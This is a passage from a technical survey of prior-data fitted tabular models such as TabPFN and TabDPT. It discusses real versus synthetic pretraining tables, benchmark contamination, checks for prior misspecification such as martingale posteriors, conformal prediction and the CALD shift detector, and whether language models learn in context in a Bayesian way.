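The larger corpora in the table also helped more, so it is hard to attribute the gain to realism. Garg and colleagues say that TabPFN v2's synthetic training used a context size of 2,048, while their test datasets had up to 10,000 rows. The continued pretraining used up to 20,000 rows per table, or fewer for wide tables because of a 400,000-cell limit. It therefore trained the network on table sizes that were in the test data but not in its earlier training. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased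 the maximum size from 2,048 to 20,000 rows.

The main experiments in *Real-TabPFN* can't separate the effect of real data from the effect of table size. They don't include the natural control, which would be to continue training v2 on equally large synthetic tables with everything else unchanged.

Other experiments suggest that training on larger tables can by itself improve performance a lot. Kolberg and colleagues fixed v2's poor performance on very wide cancer data by continuing its training on wider synthetic tables, with no real data. In *TabDPT-Turbo*, Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on real tables, one with at most 1,024 rows per table and the other with up to 16,384. The second did consistently better, even though both processed the same total number of rows per batch.

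Some evidence suggests that table size isn't the whole explanation. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-2.5 on larger synthetic tables than it used for v2, and further training on 43 real tables still brought what the company calls a strong improvement. On TabArena's classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN-2.5 without the real data already beat AutoGluon 1.4, a combination of many models tuned for four hours, and the version trained on real data extended the lead. But the real tables may still have been larger than most of the synthetic ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real data either.

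Not all of the 43 tables contain real data. They include "artificial-characters" and two tables whose names begin with "BNG", a prefix for data that OpenML contributors generated from Bayesian networks fitted to smaller datasets.

Prior Labs pretrained TabPFN-3 without real data, and it finished 72 Elo points above the tuned and ensembled real-data version of TabPFN-2.5 on TabArena. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 72-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. The new architecture probably accounts for part of the improvement, but real data isn't necessary for leading results.

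### TabDPT and the shortage of real tasks

Ma and colleagues collected 123 OpenML tables, but a real table usually has only one label column, so these provided few ready-made tasks. They created more by choosing a random column as the label, then shuffling and dropping some of the others. A table with 30 columns allows about 16 billion combinations of a label and a set of features. The network began to overfit after about 50 passes through the data when trained only on the original labels, but kept improving for about 500 when the label columns were chosen at random.

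The TabDPT paper also compares this network with one of the same architecture trained on tables from TabPFN v1's generator. For the same amount of computation, the network trained on real tables always had the lower test loss. This shows that real tables were better than one early generator, but newer generators are considerably better than that one. The final TabDPT model performed about as well as TabPFN v2. On the CC18 classification benchmark, TabDPT's accuracy was 88.4% against 87.2% for TabPFN v2, but their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.933 and 0.932. On the CTR23 regression benchmark, their $R^2$ values were 0.742 and 0.740.

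More real data should help further. Ma and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with

$$\ell(P, D) = A P^{-0.42} + B D^{-0.39} + E ,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of table cells, and $A$, $B$ and $E$ are constants. Ten times as many cells would reduce the middle term by about 59%. But the formula doesn't distinguish between longer tables and more tables. Extra rows from one hospital give a more precise picture of that hospital, whereas a table from a new field adds relationships that the network may never have seen.

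TabDPT 1.2 is an imperfect test of this scaling. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues trained it on 1,445 OpenML tables, about thirteen times as many as for version 1.1, with 6.4 times as many cells. It ranked fourth on TabArena-Lite, a version of the benchmark that needs less compute, ahead of TabDPT 1.1, TabPFN v2 and XGBoost but behind the newest pretrained models. The researchers also changed the architecture, the loss and the context length, so it isn't clear how much the additional tables contributed. TabDPT 1.2 is still sensitive to useless columns.

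When cleaning their data, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found that tables with too few columns could harm performance, and removed all those with fewer than ten. This fits the results for web tables, since the CommonCrawl tables that made TabPFN v2 worse had seven features on average. Narrow tables may contain too little information about most of their columns to make useful prediction tasks.

### Eleven priors, one small network

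Türkmen and colleagues compared real and synthetic priors more directly. They trained the small network nanoTabPFN separately on 250,000 tasks from each of eleven priors, two of which they built from OpenML tables. All tasks had at most 512 rows and 16 features, so the real tables had no advantage in size. The next table gives the average results on 16 TabArena classification datasets. TabForestPFN is the tree-based model of den Breejen and colleagues, and TICL is a model whose prior closely resembles TabPFN v1's.

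| Prior | Mean AUC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, neural and tree SCMs | 0.865 | 2.69 |
| TICL | 0.866 | 2.94 |
| TabICL, neural SCMs | 0.864 | 3.50 |
| TabPFN v1, mixture | 0.857 | 5.50 |
| TabForestPFN, decision trees | 0.855 | 5.50 |
| TabPFN v1, neural networks | 0.852 | 6.00 |
| TabICL, tree SCMs | 0.836 | 6.88 |
| TabForestPFN, nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 7.00 |
| Real tables, random labels | 0.844 | 7.31 |
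| TabForestPFN, random projections | 0.833 | 8.50 |
| Real tables, original labels | 0.781 | 10.19 |

Real tables with their original labels came last by a wide margin. Random labels raised the AUC by 0.063, although the two real priors have similar summary statistics. Türkmen and colleagues think the random labels helped by making the tasks more varied, and they cite earlier work in which a network learned to generalise from a single real table once it had enough different labels and feature subsets. This fits the idea that varied rules matter more than realistic columns, as does their result for the nearest-neighbour prior, which was among the least similar to real data but did about as well as real tables with random labels.

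This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found real tables better than TabPFN v1's generator. The experiments differ in architecture and test datasets, among other things, and Ma and colleagues built each context from similar rows. Table size could also be part of the reason. Cutting a table of 50,000 rows to 512 makes the comparison between priors fair, but it may remove much of what makes a large real table useful.

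Table dimensions also mattered for the synthetic priors. Among four settings with 200 or 500 rows and 10 to 50 features, the network did best with 500 rows and 10 features, the setting whose ratio of features to rows was closest to that of the test datasets. Developers who add real tables can therefore easily mistake the benefit of better-matched dimensions for a benefit of realism.

None of this directly contradicts Real-TabPFN. Türkmen and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas Garg and colleagues made small corrections to a network that had already been trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Real data may be too scarce to teach a network a general method but still useful for adjusting one.

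### Test tables in the training data

Training on public tables, unlike synthetic ones, risks contamination, meaning that a benchmark table was also in the training data. A good score may then partly reflect memory. Contamination is common because developers take both training and test tables from the same few repositories. *TabSTAR* (2025) rejected two earlier models as baselines for this reason. One had trained on more than 2,000 public datasets, which overlapped heavily with the benchmark. *TabGift* (2026), a model that generates tables, trains on 72 tables from CC18 and CTR23, so neither full benchmark can fairly test it.

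Garg and colleagues used five checks to keep test data out of Real-TabPFN's training:

1. They accepted only tables with more than 10,000 rows, since all the test datasets were smaller.
2. They compared the datasets' identifiers, names and dimensions.
3. They compared the names of the features.
4. They compared hashes of rows and columns, which are short codes that match when the contents are identical.
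5. They read the datasets' descriptions to find tables with a common source.

The last check is needed because a test dataset may be a small sample from a larger table, which would easily pass the first check. Prior Labs extended this procedure for TabPFN-2.5 and also checked against TabArena and its own internal benchmarks.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues say that TabDPT 1.2 was the first version whose developers removed training tables overlapping with TabArena, so earlier versions may have been trained on some of the test tables. For its own training, *FTFM* took TabDPT's original 123 tables and removed any that overlapped with TabArena or BeyondArena, which left 108. Ma and colleagues report that TabDPT, then in an earlier version, ranked third on the TabArena leaderboard in January 2026. The overlap probably doesn't explain much of that result, since version 1.2 did even better without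 it, but the other changes in version 1.2 make this hard to judge.

The measured amount of contamination also depends on the detection method. *FlexTab* (2026) checked about 300,000 training tables against 158 test tables. Exact row matching found matches for eight of the test tables. A second method, which estimates overlap from a numerical summary of each table, found that almost every test table overlapped by more than 50% with at least one training table. Exact matching misses copies with rounded or rescaled values, while the summaries can flag tables that are merely similar. The true number of contaminated test tables is presumably between the two results.

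Testing a model on tables from its training data doesn't always raise its scores noticeably. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) found that up to a third of its benchmark tables might be in the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to tables. Yet the difference between Tabula-8B and XGBoost was larger on tables that were definitely not in the training data. Similarly, Klötergens and colleagues found TabDPT no more consistent on tables from its training data than on others.

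*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) says that TabPFN avoids benchmark contamination entirely by training on synthetic tables, but real data can still influence a synthetic prior. For TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs trained about 100 models with different settings, including those of the synthetic data generator, and scored them on an in-house collection of datasets. It then used TabPFN v2 to predict which of 10,000 other combinations of settings would do best. If the collection had overlapped with a benchmark, this process could have selected a prior that suited the benchmark, even though no network trained on its rows.

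### What a few hundred tables leave out

Real tables contain realistic combinations of irregularities that developers may not think to program into a synthetic data generator. A hospital table might have missing values mostly among emergency patients, rounded measurements from one ward, and two columns that record nearly the same thing. A generator can imitate each of these, but someone first has to notice it and decide how often it should occur.

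A collection of real tables is still a narrow prior. Random labels can produce billions of tasks from one hospital's records, but all of them come from the same joint distribution of columns. Even 1,445 tables contain at most 1,445 such distributions, whereas a synthetic generator produces a new one with every table. Public repositories also contain only what people were willing and allowed to publish, so confidential bank records and unusual laboratory measurements are probably rare in them. An analyst with such data can't assume that the real tables used to train a network included anything similar.

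Real tables also don't include the true labelling rule. Researchers see only one noisy label per row, so they can measure the network's total error but not how much of it a better predictor could have avoided.

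## Can a user tell that the prior does not fit?

A PFN computes its probabilities as if its prior were right, so they are not a reliable sign of whether the prior fits. Baesens and colleagues note that a PFN's calibration holds only for tasks that its prior captures adequately. With the coin prior that allowed only 0.3 and 0.6, exact inference put almost all the probability on 0.6 after 50 heads in 100 flips, and nothing in the posterior indicated that the coin was fair. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about Bayesian posteriors in general.

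A trained network's output may be even harder to interpret. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for training networks to do Bayesian inference, the output on data unlike the training simulations may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

### Uncertainty about the average label

The PPD mixes noise in the labels with doubt about the task. A 50% probability of heads could come from 1,000 balanced flips or from no flips at all. Martingale posteriors separate the two by simulating more data from the model's own predictions:

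1. Draw a label for the query from the PPD.
2. Add the query and this label to the context, and update the PPD.
3. Repeat many times and average the drawn labels.
4. Start again from the original context, and see how much the average varies between runs.

If every heads probability is equally likely in advance, the average can end up anywhere between 0 and 1 before any flips are observed. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the average ends up between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 95% of runs. With exact inference, this procedure gives the Bayesian posterior for the average label.

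Under exact inference, a label drawn from the PPD leaves the next prediction unchanged on average, and the martingale posterior is named for this property. Transformers violate it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) therefore use the network only for the first PPD, which they then update with a simple formula. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) run TabPFN at every step in *TabMGP* and still find coverage close to the stated level.

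These methods measure the uncertainty that comes from a finite context, which causes context error, but they don't test the starting PPD. Nagler and Rügamer prove that if two starting PPDs differ, the resulting posteriors differ by at least as much, apart from a term that shrinks as rows are added. For the fair coin under the prior that allows only 0.3 and 0.6, an exact martingale posterior would put the long-run share of heads at 0.6 in 99.9% of runs.

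Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, also allow for bias, meaning an error that remains after averaging over many contexts of the same size. Their method predicts each context label from other rows and records the errors. It then creates new contexts by adding the errors back to the predictions with random signs, and reruns the network on each one. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the new estimates at the query, and $r$ is the largest distance of any of them from the original estimate, the 95% interval extends

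$$1.96\,s + r$$

in each direction. In a test with 300 rows from a noisy quadratic, TabPFN-2.6's estimate near the edge of the data was off by 1.25 on average. Intervals based on $s$ alone contained the true average 68% of the time, and TabCUQ's contained it 94% of the time. The price is width: TabCUQ's intervals were typically about twice as wide as those of an ideal method that knows the bias.

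The extra margin $r$ doesn't protect against every gap in the prior. Suppose a network can fit only straight lines, and the labels follow a sine wave. TabCUQ scatters the new labels around the network's line, and the random signs remove the wave, so the network fits nearly the same line every time. With enough rows, the interval becomes narrow and misses the wave. Shi and colleagues prove coverage only for kernel regression, a much simpler method, and their proof requires the bias to be small relative to the margin.

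One can also train a network to predict the errors directly. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* does this with generated tasks, where the true average is known. On 32 kinds of task absent from training, its 95% intervals covered the true average 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for Nagler and Rügamer's method. This is encouraging, but the network learned how large errors usually are from another set of designed tasks, so a user with unusual data still has to ask whether those tasks resemble their data.

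### Held-out labels and a simple baseline

The most direct check, which requires no access to the prior, is to hide some labels, predict them with the PFN and a few simple methods, and compare the losses. The baselines should make different assumptions, for example logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. If one of them has a clearly lower loss, the PFN is a poor choice for this table, whether the cause is the prior, the table's size or the network.

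Small differences in loss take many labels to establish. Suppose the PFN's log loss on 200 held-out loans is 0.02 nats per row worse than logistic regression's, and the difference varies between rows with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is then 0.021, so the result could easily be chance. With about 900 rows, the same difference would be two standard errors.

The held-out rows must also resemble the rows the user wants to predict. In the TabularMath tests, TabPFN-2.5 nearly matched quadratic regression on random queries but did far worse on those with the largest answers. A PFN that beats every baseline may still have a prior that does not fit the data, because all the methods might miss the same pattern.

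### The running log loss

A single held-out test uses one context size, while a running test covers many by predicting the second row's label from the first row, the third from the first two, and so on, then adding up the log losses. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) calls such a total the prequential ("predictive sequential") loss. For exact inference, it equals the negative log probability of the whole label sequence under the prior. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) uses this relationship to compare priors, since the prior that gives the data a higher probability also has a lower total loss.

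For the coin example, the table shows the probability of the actual result under two priors, one that allows only heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 and one in which every heads probability is equally likely.

| Flip | Result | Only 0.3 and 0.6 | Every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | tails | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | tails | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 4 | heads | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Total log loss | | 2.98 | 3.40 |

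The wrong prior is ahead by 0.42 nats, because it leaves less to learn from the data. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the totals are 72.0 nats for the wrong prior and 71.4 for the rival, so the odds favour the rival by less than 2 to 1. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the totals are 714.3 and 696.4, and the odds for the rival are tens of millions to 1.

How the gap changes as the context grows is at least as informative as its size. With exact inference, the gap levels off if the true task has too little weight in the prior, and keeps growing if the task is missing from it. A growing gap can also mean that the network handles larger contexts badly, so it doesn't prove that the prior does not fit.

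With a PFN, the total also depends on the order of the rows, so averaging over several shuffles is best. The order matters partly because the network is imperfect. But even exact inference would give somewhat different totals under an SCM prior, because each row's features are also evidence about the labelling rule, and the order determines when those features enter the calculation.

The first few rows need special treatment. Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, ran TabPFN on growing parts of a shuffled context for a different purpose. Where a part contained only one class, they replaced the network's prediction with the observed frequency. A user could instead begin the sum after, say, 20 rows for both models. The test runs the network once per row, which is slow for a large table, though predicting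 rows in blocks is faster.

### Correcting the intervals

Conformal prediction corrects intervals without requiring the user to know why they were wrong. The user sets aside some labelled rows for calibration and scores each by how badly the prediction fitted its label, using a measure such as the absolute error. With 99 calibration rows and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The interval for a new row contains every label that would score at or below that threshold.

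This works if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration rows and the new row is equally likely. The new row's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time, however bad the prior is. The guarantee fails if the new row comes from a different hospital or a later year.

The size of the correction is also a rough test of calibration. If 95% intervals have to become three times as wide, the original intervals were badly overconfident. Setting rows aside leaves fewer for the context, but Park and colleagues found that using more labels for calibration could improve coverage even as point predictions got worse.

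The guarantee covers only the average over all rows, so coverage can be poor for some of them. For classification, conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of an interval. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) grouped the rows of 112 classification datasets by the size of this set and measured coverage in the worst group. It averaged 49% to 52% for four PFNs and 53% to 54% for boosted trees, although the PFNs ranked cases better. On 20 noisy artificial datasets, it averaged 61% for the PFNs and 84% for boosted trees.

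The researchers conclude that PFNs are less reliable, but the measure may penalise accurate classifiers. A classifier that is right 97% of the time can only come down to exactly 90% coverage if some of its prediction sets are empty. An empty set never contains the label, so if the measure treats empty sets as a separate group, the worst group's coverage is zero.

### CALD

The checks so far need labels from the population that the user wants to predict. CALD, the detector that Nguyen and colleagues developed, looks for harmful shifts in new rows without labels. It works on classification as follows:

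1. Give the network its usual context, and set aside some other labelled rows from the same population as an anchor.
2. Take a batch of new rows and record the class that the network predicts for each.
3. Fine-tune only the decoder, the last layers, which turn the network's internal representation into class probabilities. The training rewards correct predictions on the anchor and any class other than the recorded one on the new rows.
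4. After 50 steps, record the log loss on the anchor.
5. Compare it with the losses from earlier runs in which the batch came from the original population. Raise an alarm if the new loss is unusually low.

If the new rows resemble the anchor, the decoder can't easily reverse its predictions on them without damaging its predictions on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. The decoder can do this with little damage if the new rows lie elsewhere in the network's internal representation. An alarm therefore means that the decoder could reverse its predictions on the new rows too easily.

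With $K$ earlier runs and an alarm threshold at the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of their losses, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and the 50 runs in the experiments, the bound is about 7%. It holds only if the user fixes all settings in advance, so it doesn't cover the main results, for which Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data known to be shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average.

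The next table shows how often CALD raised an alarm on the 14 datasets. CALD should raise an alarm only on the last seven, where the shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points.

| Dataset | Loss of accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN-2.5 | Alarms with TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | −9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | −2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1.5 | 8% | 13% |
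| Credit Default | 2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | 4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart Disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over datasets, CALD with TabICLv2 caught 95% of the harmful shifts and raised an alarm for 43% of the others. A far simpler detector, which reacts when the network's highest class probability is unusually low, also caught 95% and raised an alarm for 55% of the others. With TabPFN-2.5, CALD caught only 77%, with alarms for 53% of the others. So it improves on the simple detector only with TabICLv2, and then mainly by raising fewer unnecessary alarms. (The simple detector's success doesn't rehabilitate the network's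 confidence as such. It compares confidence on new rows with confidence on familiar ones.)

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift, but the condition in their theorem failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. They also measured the conflict between the two training goals directly and found it greater on familiar rows than on shifted ones in nine of the ten benchmarks, so the mechanism seems real even where the proof doesn't apply.

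CALD detects new rows that differ from the labelled rows, so it can't reveal that a whole dataset lies outside the prior. If a laboratory's old and new measurements are equally far outside the prior, the two batches look alike, and the false-alarm bound ensures that CALD usually raises no alarm. Disagreement between separately trained networks can reveal such a dataset, but it also rises on data that fit the prior and are just difficult.

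### Comparing the whole table with the prior

Scientists who fit simulators with neural networks have worked on this problem for longer. They train a network on simulated datasets to infer a simulator's parameters, such as the infection rate in an epidemic model, and then apply it to real observations. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) adds a test to this procedure. Part of the network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, and an extra training term makes these summaries follow a standard normal distribution on simulated data. The user then measures how far the summaries of the real data are from that distribution, and repeats the measurement on fresh simulations to learn how much distance to expect by chance.

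The mismatches the test can detect depend on what information the summaries retain. In one experiment, the network had to estimate the centre of a cloud of points. With two summary numbers, which are enough to estimate the centre, the test detected a wrong prior for the centre but not a wrong spread of the points. With four numbers, it detected both. The test has little power with very few real datasets, although five were enough for a COVID-19 model.

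A PFN user usually has only one table and may not have access to the generator, which this kind of test needs. A harder problem is that the test would probably flag almost every real table as outside the prior. Davies and colleagues found that a classifier could separate real tables from TabICL's generated ones almost perfectly, yet distance from the prior hardly predicted performance. Türkmen and colleagues also found that similarity between generated and real data only partly explains how well a network performs.

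Later work has done more to improve the thresholds than to detect the kinds of misfit that the checks miss. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) sets its threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, but still misses small amounts of contamination. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) illustrates that the same observation can look ordinary under one summary statistic and impossible under another.

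Akbari (2026), in *Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference*, compared three other kinds of check on simulated X-ray spectra. All three detected a spectral line that the simulator lacked, but none did better than chance at detecting a 3% error in the detector's energy scale, presumably because the simulator can produce nearly the same spectrum with different parameters. Akbari addressed this by including random scale errors in the training simulations, which amounts to widening the prior.

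### When only the labelling rule changes

Without labels, some failures are impossible to detect. Suppose a bank's new applicants have exactly the same distribution of incomes and debts as its old ones, but a recession raises the default rate from 5% to 15% at every combination of income and debt. The old labelled loans and the new unlabelled applications then have the same joint distribution as they would have had without the recession. Any detector that uses only these data must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases:

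$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{rule changed}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{rule unchanged}).$$

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the recession only 5% of the time, however many applications it checks. A few labels would help. Among 100 new loans with known outcomes, the chance of ten or more defaults is about 3% under the old rule and 94% under the new one. But the bank may have to wait years for those outcomes.

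## What follows for a model whose prior is unknown?

Most users of a PFN can't inspect its prior. Davies and colleagues noted in May 2026 that TabPFN's developers hadn't released the settings of their prior, and that Mitra's developers hadn't released the code that generates its tables.

Publishing the generator doesn't make the whole prior explicit. Anything one can calculate from a dataset, such as the strength of a correlation or the effect of a drug, has some distribution across the generated datasets, whether or not a developer chose it. These induced priors aren't written in the code, so one has to run it and measure them.

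### A prior that nobody chose

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, found an induced prior that biases estimates of treatment effects. Suppose radiotherapy shrinks tumours by half a standard deviation on average, but doctors give it mostly to patients with large tumours. Treated and untreated patients might then end up with tumours of the same average size, and a raw comparison would suggest that the treatment does nothing. This distortion is called confounding, and the paper measures it by

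$$\Delta = \text{true average effect} - (\text{mean of treated} - \text{mean of untreated}).$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is −0.5. To see what PFN priors imply about $\Delta$, the researchers used the priors of TabPFN and of two PFNs built for causal questions, CausalPFN and CausalFM, to generate sets of 512 datasets with 10,000 rows each. TabPFN's generator has no treatments, so they added treatments in the same style. For all three priors, $\Delta$ was heavily concentrated around zero.

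Confounding requires the same patient characteristics to influence both the treatment and the outcome. If a generator draws the treatment rule and the outcome rule separately, they rarely depend on the same characteristics in the same way, so confounding is usually weak even if nobody chose to make it so. For two random linear rules over $d$ independent characteristics, the correlation between the rules has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is only 0.2 for 25 characteristics.

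Exact inference under such a prior pulls the estimated effect towards the raw comparison, which in the example means towards zero. If the prior includes strongly confounded datasets, enough data will remove the bias. But the intervals may narrow faster than the bias shrinks, and then they still miss the true effect. Melnychuk and colleagues can't calculate how large the bias is for a particular PFN.

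Their correction uses the network's own errors. Let $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ be the predicted average outcomes with and without treatment for a patient with characteristics $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the predicted probability of treatment. For a patient with treatment $a$ (1 or 0) and outcome $y$, the corrected estimate averages

$$\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) + \frac{a - \pi(x)}{\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))}\,\big(y - \mu_a(x)\big).$$

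If the network underestimates how much radiotherapy helps, treated patients' tumours turn out smaller than predicted, and the last term moves the estimate in the right direction. That term gives the most weight to patients who were unlikely to get the treatment they received.

Computing an interval as well as an estimate requires random draws of the whole functions $\mu$ and $\pi$, but a PFN gives only a separate predictive distribution for each query. The same distributions are compatible with functions that jump independently at each point, shift up and down as a whole, or vary smoothly. Melnychuk and colleagues get smooth draws from martingale posteriors, using the simple update formula of Nagler and Rügamer.

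One study compared two corrected and two uncorrected versions of a TabPFN-based estimate on 77 benchmark datasets. A corrected version came closest to the distribution of the standard statistical estimator in 71% of runs. CausalPFN gained less from the correction, probably because its training already included each patient's outcomes both with and without treatment. In simulations with more than about 5,000 training rows, the error that the correction can't remove started to grow again, because TabPFN estimates treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly.

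The method corrects one chosen quantity. A user interested in another quantity needs a different correction, and must first suspect that the prior implies something odd about that quantity.

### The argument for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It can then pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, much as a PFN does from a table. This similarity suggests an argument:

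1. Training on many tasks gives a network something like a prior over tasks.
2. Nobody knows the support of this prior.
3. Networks that agree on all data from the support can differ outside it.
4. So good performance on familiar tasks gives no grounds for confidence on unfamiliar ones.

Every language model has a prior in a weak sense. Multiplying its next-token probabilities along a text gives a probability for the whole text, and every prediction follows from this distribution by conditioning. This is true even of an untrained network, so it isn't evidence of what the model has learned. A more informative claim is that the distribution is a mixture of recognisable tasks, such as predicting flips of coins with different biases, and that the model reweights these tasks correctly as it receives examples.

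There is some evidence that trained predictors can behave like Bayesian ones. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a proof that an ideal predictor, trained on a mixture of simple random text generators, can do implicit Bayesian inference over them. It also cites controlled tasks in which small transformers approximate exact posterior predictions. According to the paper, the proof requires specific assumptions and doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

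### Does the model behave like any Bayesian?

One can test whether a model behaves as a Bayesian without knowing its prior. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions must have the martingale property described earlier, so observations that the model generates itself shouldn't shift its predictions on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by showing language models 50 coin flips, letting them generate more, and checking whether the average share of heads drifted. After 50 flips, the prior over coins hardly matters, so a clear failure rules out Bayesian behaviour under any reasonable prior.

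Over 25 generated coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of exact inference, though GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more common over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers scattered around a fixed mean. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The models, which also included GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

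The conclusion is also a little too strong. The paper acknowledges that small lapses add up. If a model departs from Bayesian inference at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model whose prior allows the coin to change over time may also not treat the flips as interchangeable, so it can be perfectly Bayesian and still fail this test.

Kobialka and colleagues show that on tabular data, even exact inference can fail a martingale check if the prior isn't separable. In their two-task example from earlier, the feature is usually 0 in the task where every label is 1, and usually 1 in the task where every label is 0. With an empty context, a query with feature 0 has label 1 with probability 0.8. If the tester adds a row with feature 1 and draws its label from the PPD, that label is 1 with probability 0.2, and either label identifies the task.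 The average prediction for the original query therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the check fails even though the inference is exact.

The drift occurs because the tester chose the new row's feature, but the inference uses it as evidence about the task. A drift in TabPFN's predictions therefore isn't by itself evidence against the network. The language-model tests don't have this problem, because their coin flips and numbers have no features.

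The contradictions that Klötergens and colleagues found in tabular models vary greatly in size. On ten classification datasets, TabPFN-3's direct predictions differed from those averaged over a missing column by 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points on average, but by as much as 66 points on a single row of the wine data. By the paper's inequality, the combined excess log loss of the predictions involved is at least 0.44 nats for a 66-point difference and at least 0.0025 nats for a 5-point difference. Google's TabFM was the most consistent classifier, but across the models, consistency wasn't strongly related to accuracy.

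So these networks only approximate Bayesian inference at best, and they sometimes deviate from it widely. That weakens the first step of the argument, but it doesn't make the networks more trustworthy on unfamiliar tasks, where exact inference would at least be predictable.

### Can we read the prior off the answers?

If we could recover a language model's prior from its behaviour, its support might not stay unknown. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this on GPT-4 with a method that psychologists use on people. For coins, it works as follows:

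1. Tell the model how many of 10 flips came up heads.
2. Ask how many heads to expect in 100 flips of the same coin.
3. Simulate 10 flips of a coin with that share of heads.
4. Report the result to the model and repeat.

If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, this procedure alternates between drawing a coin's chance of heads given some flips and drawing flips given that chance. In the long run, the answers follow the model's prior, whatever the starting flips were. After 12 rounds in each of 100 chains, GPT-4's answers were mostly near 0% or 100% heads. This resembles the results for people, but it is an implausible prior for real coins.

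Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such belief could give the same result. If the model just repeats the share of heads it was shown, chance moves that share up or down in each round until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. The average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the share of heads, falls by 10% per round, so a chain that starts at 50% has covered most of the distance to the extremes after 12 rounds.

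Cui and Yu's remedy is to vary the starting flips, because a true prior shouldn't depend on them. GPT-4o mini's results did depend on them, almost exactly as they would if the model repeated the observed share of heads. Two Claude models settled around 50% from every start. GPT-4o always ended near 100%, but Cui and Yu attribute this to its tendency to avoid answering zero heads, not to a prior that favors biased coins. Consistent results therefore don't always reveal a prior. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so its result could still reflect a real prior. When they asked about life expectancy instead of coins, all the models gave consistent results.

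Convergence may not require Bayesian inference, since *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners. Zhu and Griffiths tested one elicited prior against GPT-4's separate judgments of how strongly a protein affects a gene. The prior added little information in this test, predicting the judgments about as well as a uniform prior did. Its typical error was 0.19 instead of 0.21 for proteins that promote an effect, and 0.27 instead of 0.26 for proteins that prevent one.

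A further difficulty, which *PriorProbe* (2026) notes for human subjects, is that different combinations of a prior and a way of weighing evidence can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one forecaster has a prior worth five heads and five tails and counts every flip fully. Another has a prior worth one head and one tail but gives each flip a fifth of its proper weight. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, their predictions are

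$$\frac{5+k}{10+n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+k/5}{2+n/5},$$

which are always equal. No question about coin flips can reveal which prior is at work. *AutoElicit* (2024) takes a more limited approach. It has the language model make predictions with a specified kind of formula, such as a linear one, and fits the coefficients to the answers. One can then test whether the model uses the same prior in context that it states when asked. This works only if the model really follows the specified formula.

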